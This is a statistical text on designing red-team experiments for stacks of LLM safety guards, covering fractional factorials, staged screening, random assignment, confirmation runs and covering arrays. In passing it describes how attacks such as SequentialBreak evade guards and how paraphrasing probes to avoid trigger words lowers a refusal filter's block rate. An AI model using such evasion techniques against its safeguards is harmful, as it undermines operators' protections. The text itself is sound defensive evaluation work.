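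Meng and colleagues ran each model five times with different random seeds for generating answers, but they trained each defense only once. As in a split-plot design with one model of each kind, their significance tests can show that two particular models differ, but not that training the defense again would have the same effect.

Cancellation also happens when a tester averages over attacks. When Luo and Han added the Self-Reminder prompt to Llama Guard and WildGuard, the average reduction in attack success stayed at 83.7 percent, but one attack's success rate on Vicuna rose from 4 to 10 percent, and another's on GPT-3.5 fell from 11 to 2 percent. With 100 goals, the rise could be chance, but the fall is less likely to be. A screen based on the average would have shown no effect from the prompt.

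A reasonable compromise is to group only the layers that block, and to test prompts and model changes individually. Woods and Lewis note that experimenters usually keep a group after the first stage even on weak evidence of an effect, because nobody retests a dropped factor. The first stage also needs a demanding measurement. On one of Meng and colleagues' models, adding a safety defense did not change the results of direct requests for private information, but an attack that extracts e-mail addresses from training data succeeded 60 percent more often.

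### A staged screen of 15 defenses

Luo and Han's own procedure, CASCADE, is also a screen in stages, and it chose the defenses behind this text's worked example:

1. They sorted 19 attacks into five groups and kept five strong ones. They dropped one whole group, in which the attacker asks the model to play a fixed character, because on the newer models it did worse than plain requests.
2. At each stage of the pipeline, they measured how much single defenses and combinations degraded ordinary answers, and kept the best four of each size.
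3. They attacked the survivors and chose preferred configurations for security, answer quality or low memory use.
4. They combined the preferred configurations across stages, kept the four two-stage and four three-stage combinations with the best answers, and attacked those.

Each step saves a lot of work by ruling out options early. Step 2 eliminated four of the 15 defenses before they were tested against any attack. That is reasonable for an operator who can't accept worse answers, but it leaves the security of those defenses unmeasured. Step 4 covers only eight combinations. Luo and Han acknowledge that their procedure is guaranteed to find the best overall pipeline only if the stages are independent, since two configurations that look mediocre separately might work well together.

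Their results let us check that assumption. For operators who care most about answer quality, they recommend Prompt Guard 2 and GPT-OSS-Safeguard on the input, with Llama Guard and WildGuard on the output. Together, these guards leave 5.4 percent of attack success, compared with the 2.9 percent expected if the guards were independent.

About two-thirds of that 5.4 comes from one attack, SequentialBreak, which hides a harmful request in a series of harmless ones. It still succeeds for 20 percent of goals on Vicuna and 16 percent on GPT-3.5. Both pairs of guards are relatively weak against it, so part of the gap comes from averaging over attacks. Multiplying the residuals separately for each attack and model, then averaging, raises the prediction from 2.9 to 3.7.

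Some of the rest may be an artifact. The input pair alone stopped every attempt of the Adaptive attack, but with the output guards added, the attack succeeded on 3 percent of goals on both models. Adding guards that only block can't raise an attack's success rate. The attack uses a fixed template, so Prompt Guard should have made the same decisions each time. Something probably differed between the two sets of runs. The combined figure is higher than the input pair's figure in five of the ten pairings of attack and model. Replacing those five with the input pair's figures would lower the residual from 5.4 to about 4.4, which is still more than independence predicts.

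The overlap means that rankings from step 3 don't reliably predict the ranking in step 4. For example, an operator worried about SequentialBreak might do better with a second-choice output guard that handles it well than with the pair that has the best average. However, the overlap doesn't show that Luo and Han recommended the wrong pipeline.

### Letting earlier results choose the next run

Foldovers and group screens adapt the design once or a few times. A tester could also choose each run based on all the previous ones. In *Deep Adaptive Bayesian Screening*, Lejeune Herman, Strouwen and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network on simulated experiments to do this. After the last run, a statistical model gives the probability that each factor is active.

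The method assumes sparsity, strong heredity and no interactions among three or more factors. It also assumes that the noise is the same size in every run, which isn't true when success rates are near 0 or 100 percent.

Lejeune Herman and colleagues argue that under these assumptions, adapting helps only when there are fewer runs than effects to screen. Their simulations mostly support this. They scored each method from 0 to 1 on how well it identified the active factors. With 15 factors and four runs, the adaptive method scored 0.16 and the best fixed design 0.03, while a simpler method that drops factors in batches scored 0.29. With eight runs, the adaptive method scored highest, at 0.45. With ten or more runs, it was no better than the fixed design, and at 16 runs both scored about 0.8.

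In another simulation, with 26 factors and 16 runs, 30 percent of the factors that the adaptive method identified as active were inactive, compared with 38 percent for the fixed design. These gains are modest, and they come from simulated data that satisfied all of the method's assumptions. *Optimal Designs for Two-Stage Inference* (2023) describes the usual expectation in screening, which is that roughly 20 percent of factors cause 80 percent of the variation. A stack in which most layers work is far from meeting that expectation.

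Adaptive methods are more attractive for finding interactions, because there are so many to test. Eight layers have 36 main effects and two-layer interactions in total, so almost any practical experiment has too few runs to estimate them all. But the method's 95 percent intervals for active interactions contained the true value only about 75 percent of the time.

### Switching layers on at random

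A tester can also choose configurations at random. Shyamal, Zhang and Uhler (2025), in *Probabilistic Factorial Experimental Design for Combinatorial Interventions*, studied experiments in which each unit gets a random combination of treatments. They had cell biology in mind, where researchers can set the dose of each treatment but can't control which cells take it up. In red-teaming, each attempt would be a unit, and the software would randomly turn each layer on or off before it.

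If interactions above order k are zero, for any chosen k, a probability of one-half for each treatment is provably close to the best choice for estimating all the remaining effects together. In a large enough experiment, the squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of units.

For n to be "large enough" in the proof, it must grow roughly with the cube of the number of effects. Eight layers with two-layer interactions have 37 effects, counting the mean, and the cube of 37 is about 51,000. Much smaller experiments worked well in simulations. With eight treatments, no interactions and 64 units, random assignment had an average squared error of 0.16, compared with 0.14 for a standard resolution V fraction.

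The fixed fraction is slightly more precise when its assumptions hold. When they don't, randomization turns the resulting bias into random error that shrinks with more attempts, an advantage that matters for safety layers. In the half fraction of three guards, the AB interaction adds 24.7 points to the estimate for C, however many attempts the tester makes. With random assignment, the sign of AB matches the sign of C in about half of the attempts and differs in the other half, so the interaction mostly cancels out. The remaining random error has a standard deviation of 24.7 ÷ √n, or 0.4 points with 4,800 attempts.

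Shyamal and colleagues' theory does not cover cases where k is chosen wrongly, but they simulated five treatments with interactions of every order and analyzed the results as if there were none above order two, three or four. One-half still gave the smallest errors in these simulations.

Random assignment suits filters and prompts that software can switch for each request, but not retrained models. It also doesn't work if the defenses change with every query while an attacker searches for a prompt over hundreds of queries. The tester can instead draw one random configuration per search, but then n is the number of searches. With 100 searches, the error from AB would have a standard deviation of about 2.5 points.

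A probability of one-half also means that the full stack of eight layers comes up in only one attempt out of 256. An operator who mainly cares about configurations near the full stack could switch each layer on with a probability of 90 percent. The full stack would then come up in 43 percent of attempts, but the estimates of the effects would be less precise.

### Confirming the chosen configuration

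The winning configuration's measured result is probably too good, whichever method picked it, because luck helped it win. *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models* (Abdulkadir, 2025) used a two-stage search in which this could have been a serious problem. Four optional safety prompts and three filter settings around Mistral-7B gave 48 configurations. A search program tried 24 configurations on ten test prompts from each of three data sets, then retested the best five on 50 prompts from each.

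With ten prompts and a true success rate of 45 percent, the standard error is 16 points. If all 24 configurations were equally good and their errors independent, the highest-scoring one would look about 30 points better than it was. Retesting the finalists removes most of this overestimate. The winners did match the best configurations from a full test of all 48.

Abdulkadir describes the reduction in prompts as an order of magnitude, but that holds only for the first stage, the search, which used 720 prompts compared with 7,200 for the full test. The retest used another 750, so the whole procedure used about a fifth as many prompts as the full test.

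The retest could not correct a problem with the judge. One filter setting replaced every answer that a classifier rated as at least 50 percent likely to be harmful. The same classifier then judged the results, and with no safety prompts it still rated 44 percent of the final answers to malware requests as harmful. Presumably these included some of the filter's own replacement refusals. A confirmation run should therefore use a different judge, or people, for at least a sample of the answers. Even a well-chosen judge makes many mistakes. Luo and Han's judge agreed with their own labels on 82 percent of sampled answers from undefended models and 90 percent from defended ones.

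New goals are just as important. Luo and Han retested their three recommended pipelines on two newer models using 200 goals, only 13.5 percent of which overlapped with the original set. They did not retest any of the rejected pipelines, so we don't know whether the ranking still held.

A confirmation run with enough attempts also tests the model behind the forecast. In the 16-run design for eight layers, a forecast from the main effects for an untested configuration has a standard error of about 1.7 points, and the result of a 300-attempt confirmation run has a standard error of 2.3. The difference between the two has a standard error of 2.9, so only a gap of about 6 points or more would be clear evidence of missing interactions. With 2,000 attempts in the confirmation run, a gap of about 4 points would be enough. Detecting much smaller gaps requires a more precise first experiment, because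 most of the remaining error is in the forecast.

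## Which safety claims a fraction can support

Testers usually run a fraction to justify a decision, either to drop a layer or to release the full stack. The argument from the results to the decision has four premises:

1. The fraction gave these estimates of the layers' effects.
2. The interactions aliased with those effects are negligible.
3. The attacks in the test represent the attacks that the system will face.
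4. The configurations in the test bear on the one that the operator will deploy.

Concluding that a layer can be removed, or that the full stack is safe to a stated level, requires all four premises. The runs provide evidence on only some of them.

### What the runs can contradict

Repeating the attacks will expose an estimate that was due to chance. The assumption that the aliased interactions are negligible is much harder to test, and a saturated design can't test it at all. For example, a half fraction of three guards gives four residuals, and some combination of a mean and three main effects will fit them exactly, whatever their values.

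A larger fraction has spare columns, and a large estimate in one of them shows that some interaction exists. In the eight-run design for four layers, the estimate of +20.0 for AB + CD shows that the stack has at least one pairwise interaction. But the estimate for A also contains BCD, and the eight runs can't show that BCD is small. To show that, the tester needs other runs or knowledge from outside the experiment, such as the fact that a success rate can't be negative.

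Experimenters often leave out interactions even when their data could show them. In *Factorial Designs, Model Selection, and (Incorrect) Inference in Randomized Experiments*, Muralidharan, Romero and Wüthrich (2025) looked at 27 factorial experiments published in five leading economics journals between 2007 and 2017, and found that 19 used a model that ignores interactions. Such a model detects effects more easily if the interactions are zero, but leads to wrong inferences if they are not.

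Every row of the design uses the same attacks, so no choice of rows can show that those attacks are representative. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) argues that attack success rates often can't support a claim that one system is safer than another. A factorial experiment avoids part of this problem because it compares versions of one system under the same attacks, goals and judge, but its ranking of the layers still holds only for those attacks.

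Maiorano tested how much the wording of attacks matters. With the scanner's original probes, the refusal filter had removed every finding for jailbreaks and for attempts to extract the system prompt. A language model wrote five paraphrases of each of 60 prompts, keeping the intent but avoiding the trigger words. On these paraphrases, the filter's block rate fell by 15 percentage points for jailbreaks and by 25 points for system prompt extraction.

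The experiment settles the premise about the deployed configuration if that configuration is one of the runs. A tester can always include the full stack by choosing the signs of the generators. The undefended system is also included if every word in the defining relation has an even number of letters, as in I = ABCD. Any word with an odd number of letters, as in I = ABC, excludes the undefended system, so the tester has to add it as an extra run to calculate residuals.

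### The average effect and the effect in the deployed stack

With ten layers, a layer's main effect is the average of 512 simple effects. Only one of them compares the full stack with the same stack minus that layer. The other 511 compare stacks that lack at least one other layer, and the operator may never deploy any of those configurations.

An exact formula connects the two quantities. With three guards,

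effect of C in the full stack = C + AC + BC + ABC

For YuFeng-XGuard-Reason, this gives −6.0 + 3.8 + 3.7 − 2.4 = −0.9. In a larger stack, the tester has to add every interaction that involves the layer, and a ten-layer stack has 511 of them. The main effect is a good estimate of what removing the layer would do only if those interactions add up to roughly zero.

A layer's effect in percentage points depends on which other layers are active, even when the layers are independent. Suppose ten independent layers each stop half of the attacks that reach them. Adding one layer lowers the attack success rate by 50 points when it is the only layer, but by 0.1 points when the other nine are already active. Its main effect, which averages over all on/off combinations of the other nine, is 3.8 points. On the log scale, all three effects are the same, because the layer multiplies the success rate by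 0.5 in every case.

Medical researchers have also argued about this distinction. Walwyn, Kingkaew and colleagues (2026), in *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions*, trace the debate back to 1935 and describe two schools. Researchers in one school test two drugs in a single trial so that they need fewer patients, but want to know what each drug does without the other. ISIS-2, a trial of 17,187 patients with suspected heart attacks, tested streptokinase and aspirin in this way. Its researchers assumed that the drugs didn't interact so that they could use all the patients to answer both questions. Researchers in the other school want to estimate the main effects and the interactions themselves. Both schools can assign patients to the same four groups, so Walwyn and colleagues urge researchers to state which effect they want to estimate before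 they choose an analysis.

An operator who may remove a layer needs to know its effect when all the other layers are on. Walwyn and colleagues also report that researchers assembling treatments from many components used to keep those with good main effects and then adjust the selection for interactions. The recommended method now is to compare the expected results of whole combinations, and this would suit safety stacks too.

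### Five claims and the smallest designs that could refute them

The table lists five claims a tester might make about a stack of ten layers and, for each, the smallest design that can reliably expose the claim if it is false, assuming enough attempts per configuration.

| Claim | Smallest design | Configurations |
|---|---|---|
| This layer matters most on average | Resolution IV fraction | 32 |
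| This layer can be removed from the full stack | Full stack with and without it | 2 |
| The layers fail independently | No layers, each layer alone, and all layers | 12 |
| No pair of layers interferes | Resolution V fraction | 128 |
| The full stack's attack success rate is below a bound | Full stack | 1 |

**Which layer matters most.** A resolution IV fraction can still point to the wrong layer, but only if an interaction among three or more layers distorts the estimated main effects. If "matters most" means that losing the layer would weaken the stack most, it is better to test the full stack and the ten configurations with one layer missing. In the earlier example with an invented fourth layer, WildGuard had the largest main effect, but removing the invented layer weakened the stack most.

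Testing a claim about removing a layer takes only two configurations, the stack with the layer and the stack without it, whatever the interactions are. Two runs of 2,400 attempts each measure the difference as precisely as a 16-run design with 4,800 attempts in total measures a main effect. If 20 percent of attempts succeed, the standard error is about 1.15 percentage points in both cases. But the fraction also measures all the other layers with the same attempts.

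Where possible, scoring both configurations on the same stored answers improves precision further. Luo and Han's residuals are 16.3 percent without YuFeng-XGuard-Reason and 15.4 percent with it. With about a thousand separate outcomes for each, the standard error of the difference is 1.6 points, so removing the guard might raise the residual by 4 points or not at all. With shared answers, the tester would only need to count the attacks that this guard alone blocks. If there were nine in a thousand, the 95 percent interval would be roughly 0.4 to 1.7 points.

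Showing that either of two layers can be removed alone doesn't show that both can be removed together. Removing Llama Guard from the full stack raises the residual by 10.0 points and removing WildGuard raises it by 14.1, but removing both raises it by 68.8 because the two catch many of the same attacks. An operator who wants to remove both has to test the stack without either.

**Independence.** If the layers fail independently, the full stack's residual equals the product of the residuals with each layer alone. For the three output guards, the product is 8.1 but the measured residual is 15.4, so they don't fail independently. A match would be weaker evidence for independence than this mismatch is against it, because a pair of layers that tend to fail together can offset a pair that tend to fail on different inputs.

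**Interference.** Two layers interfere if one weakens the other, as when two upgrades to a gateway's classifiers did no harm separately but together let more attacks through. Ruling out interference requires a separate estimate for each of the 45 pairs, preferably on the log scale. A resolution IV fraction might reveal that some layers interfere, but it can miss interference that an aliased interaction cancels out.

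**A bound on the full stack.** Testing the full stack directly requires no assumptions about interactions between layers. *MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026) compared a complete set of guardrails for AI agents with no guardrails, using three agent models and six benchmarks. The guardrails reduced attack success by 71.5 to 86.3 percent, depending on the model. The fraction of the original attack success that remained therefore varied about twofold between models, so a bound measured with one model may not hold for another.

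Claims about removing a layer and about the safety of the full stack lead most directly to a decision. They also need the fewest configurations, and neither requires a fraction. Fractions are more useful earlier, when the tester has many candidate layers and hasn't yet chosen a stack to deploy.

### Forecasting a stack that nobody has run

Suppose a tester has run the half fraction consisting of no guards and the three pairs, but not the full stack. If the tester assumes the guards' effects add up, the forecast for all three guards is the impossible −14.4 percent calculated earlier. The measured value is 15.4 percent, which is 29.8 points higher. That difference is the sum of the four interactions (24.7 + 3.8 + 3.7 − 2.4).

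If the guards multiply instead, the tester can multiply the three pairs' residuals, written as fractions. Each guard appears in two of the pairs, so the product counts every guard twice, and taking the square root corrects this:

√(0.163 × 0.295 × 0.254) = 0.111

With about a thousand independent outcomes per configuration, the 95 percent interval for this forecast of 11.1 percent runs from about 10 to 12 percent. An operator with a limit of 13 percent would approve the stack, even though more than 15 percent of attack success remains. The interval reflects random error in the four runs but not the overlap between Llama Guard and WildGuard.

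The error is smaller when layers overlap less. The same calculation gives 11.3 percent for Luo and Han's three input guards, and the measured value is 12.8 percent.

Adding the three single-guard configurations lets the tester include pairwise overlaps in the model. The forecast on the log scale is then

(16.3 × 29.5 × 25.4 × 100) ÷ (33.0 × 29.2 × 84.2) = 15.1

This forecast is very close to the measured value. The forecast on the percentage scale is 24.8, so the choice of scale still matters a lot. But it would be odd to run seven configurations to avoid running the eighth, the one the operator wants to deploy.

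It is safer to use the half fraction to set a ceiling on the full stack's residual than to forecast it. If the guards can only block, adding one can't let more attacks through, so the full stack can't do worse than any of the pairs. The residual of 16.3 for Llama Guard and WildGuard is therefore a ceiling for all three guards, or about 18.2 after allowing for sampling error. This ceiling requires no assumptions about interactions, and it is much more useful than the forecast of 11.1, which is wrong. A prompt or a change to the model might help some attacks, so this reasoning doesn't hold for those layers and the tester has to run the full stack.

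### When no attack succeeds

A strong stack may stop every attack in the test. If the attacks' true success rate is p, the chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for p gives a 95 percent upper confidence limit of about 3 ÷ n. Zero successes in 300 attempts therefore only show, at that confidence level, that the rate is below about 1 percent.

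The number of attempts needed grows quickly as the bound gets stricter. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that a bound of 0.1 percent takes 2,995 attempts and a bound of 0.01 percent takes 29,956. With 520 prompts, a system that fails once in a thousand attempts would get a perfect score 59 percent of the time.

Spreading attempts over a fractional design weakens the upper bound on the full stack's attack success rate. In a 16-run design with 4,800 attempts, only 300 are against the full stack. If all 4,800 were against the full stack and none succeeded, the bound would be 0.06 percent. Attempts on the other configurations can count toward the bound only under assumptions such as that adding the missing layers can only block attacks.

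The attempts also have to be independent. Kaur points out that an expert who sends a hundred prompts, adjusting each one to the last answer, has run only one trial. Prompts written from a shared template are also correlated. With ten prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1 within templates, 300 prompts give roughly as much information as 158 independent ones, which weakens the bound from 1 percent to about 1.9 percent.

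Repeating the same probes adds no evidence if the system always responds to them in the same way. Maiorano ran the same 17 probes against the full stack ten times, and none succeeded. Even if those probes were a random sample of real attacks, zero successes in 17 would be compatible with a success rate of 16 percent.

Reports sometimes leave unclear whether they are counting prompts or answers. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, in which four of 328 prompts produced an answer judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. Anthropic had sampled five answers to each prompt. These figures put the share of prompts with a harmful answer between 0.33 and 3.09 percent, but we can't calculate from them the share of answers that were harmful, which is closer to what users experience.

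A failed attack is also weak evidence of safety if it would have failed against an unsafe system too. Kaur compares how often an attack procedure would succeed against an unsafe system and against a safe one. If the rates are 90 and 10 percent, one failed campaign divides the odds that the system is unsafe by nine. If they are 90 and 85 percent, it divides the odds by only 1.5. Measuring the first rate requires a system known to be vulnerable. The undefended run partly meets this need because it shows whether the attack works at all. A stack with a deliberately weakened layer would better test whether the attack can find a small gap.

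The bound applies only to the kind of attacks tested. Kaur compared two well-known benchmarks of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found the benchmark prompts over three times as similar to one another as to the queries. Most of those queries come from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how much the benchmarks differ from real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could settle this.

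### Searching for bad combinations

For software testers too, each added on/off switch doubles the number of configurations, but they often want to find a combination of settings that makes a program fail. For that they use **covering arrays**. In a covering array of strength t, every combination of settings for any t switches appears in at least one run. NIST's *Practical Combinatorial Testing* gives an array for ten on/off switches that covers every combination of any three in 13 runs. Covering every combination of any three among 34 switches takes only 33 runs.

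Covering only pairs takes even fewer runs, and six are enough for ten layers. One run has every layer on. Each layer is off in three of the other five runs, and no two layers are off in the same three. Any two layers are then both off in at least one run, and each is on without the other in at least one run. *FairSense* (2025), which simulates the long-term fairness of machine-learning systems, gives 12 configurations as enough for ten switches.

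A fraction of resolution R is a covering array because it includes every combination of settings for any R − 1 layers, and it also includes each combination equally often. NIST's example for three switches is the half fraction made up of the undefended system and the three pairs. It covers every pair of settings but never has all three switches on. The 12-run Plackett–Burman table covers every combination of settings for any three of eleven layers with one run fewer than the 13-run array, and it can also estimate main effects.

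Covering arrays generally lack this balance, so comparing average results with a layer on and off can mix up the effects of several layers. *TestifAI* (2026) notes that such methods are designed for diverse and complete coverage and don't model how interactions affect behavior.

The case for covering arrays rests on evidence that a few conditions are enough to trigger most software failures. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (2004), analyzed 329 error reports from a NASA data system and compared them with earlier studies of medical devices, a web browser and a web server. The table shows the percentage of failures that a tester could trigger by setting at most the given number of conditions.

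| System | One | Two | Three | Four | Most needed for any failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66 | 97 | 99 | 100 | 4 |
| Web browser | 29 | 76 | 95 | 97 | 6 |
| Web server | 42 | 70 | 89 | 96 | 6 |
| NASA data system | 68 | 93 | 98 | 100 | 4 |

NIST found an even steeper pattern in 3,045 denial-of-service vulnerabilities, flaws that let an attacker make a system unavailable. A single condition triggered 93 percent of them, and none needed more than three.

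These figures cover only failures that someone noticed and explained. For the medical devices, 109 of 342 recalls included enough detail to count the conditions. Failures that need many conditions are harder to find, so they are probably underrepresented. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* reports that, in several studies, covering combinations of four to six settings found every fault that exhaustive testing found. It adds that finding every fault is not guaranteed. None of the systems in the table was a stack of AI safeguards.

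A covering array is the better choice when the tester expects faults in how layers work together, such as a defense that loses access to stored memories when another defense wraps it, or two safeguards that together refuse harmless requests. It also makes sense when customers can choose their own settings, because many configurations will be in use. The tester needs a sign of failure that a single run can show. Crashes, refusals of harmless requests, and configurations that do worse than a smaller set of the same layers are useful signs. A successful attack is not enough, because attacks are expected to succeed when most layers are off.

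Finding the cause of a failure may take more runs, because a configuration of ten layers contains 45 pairs and 120 triples, any of which might be responsible. NIST's basic method rules out every combination that also appears in a run that passed. This works only if the responsible combination fails in every run that includes it, which isn't true when an attack succeeds only some of the time.

A search for faults would not reveal the overlap between Llama Guard and WildGuard. The pair does better than either guard alone, so no run would look like a failure. But an operator deciding whether to pay for both needs to know how much they overlap.

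### Is testing one layer at a time any better?

With a fixed budget, a tester who doesn't trust fractions will often test the undefended system and each layer alone, and only rarely run a full factorial. Forecasting the full stack from the undefended and single-layer runs assumes that the layers don't interact on whichever scale the tester uses. Those runs can't test that assumption, because none of them has two layers on.

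For the three output guards, testing each guard alone and running the half fraction that includes the undefended system can be compared directly, because both take four runs. The single-guard tests give a forecast residual for the full stack of −53.6 percent if the guards' effects add and 8.1 percent if they multiply. The half fraction gives −14.4 and 11.1 percent. The measured residual is 15.4 percent, so the fraction is closer on both scales, because its runs with two guards already reflect some of the overlap. For the input guards, the fraction's advantage is negligible when effects multiply. The single-guard tests give 11.1 percent and the fraction gives 11.3, against a measured 12.8.

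Walwyn and colleagues recount another of Fisher's reasons for varying several factors together, which is that a conclusion has a wider basis if it holds while other conditions change than if they are kept constant. A layer that reduces attack success across 16 configurations is more likely to help in a seventeenth than one tested only by itself.

The saving in observations can also be large. *Factorial Designs Help to Understand How Psychological Therapy Works* describes a trial that needed 632 participants in total to detect a small effect of each of seven components of a depression treatment. Seven separate trials with the same precision would each have needed about that many.

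I find this defense convincing when the alternative is testing each layer alone, but less so when the alternative is removing layers one at a time from the full stack. For three guards, that also takes four runs, and it measures the full stack's residual and how much removing each guard changes it, without any assumption about interactions. But it gives little information about stacks with several layers removed, which matters if the operator hopes to use one.

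With ten layers, a tester can run both a 32-run resolution IV fraction that includes the full stack and the ten configurations with one layer missing. Together they take 42 runs, or about 1.3 million queries at Luo and Han's rate. The ten added runs also help check the analysis of the fraction. On the log scale, a layer that acts independently should have the same effect in the full stack as it has on average, so a clear difference means that it interacts with another layer.
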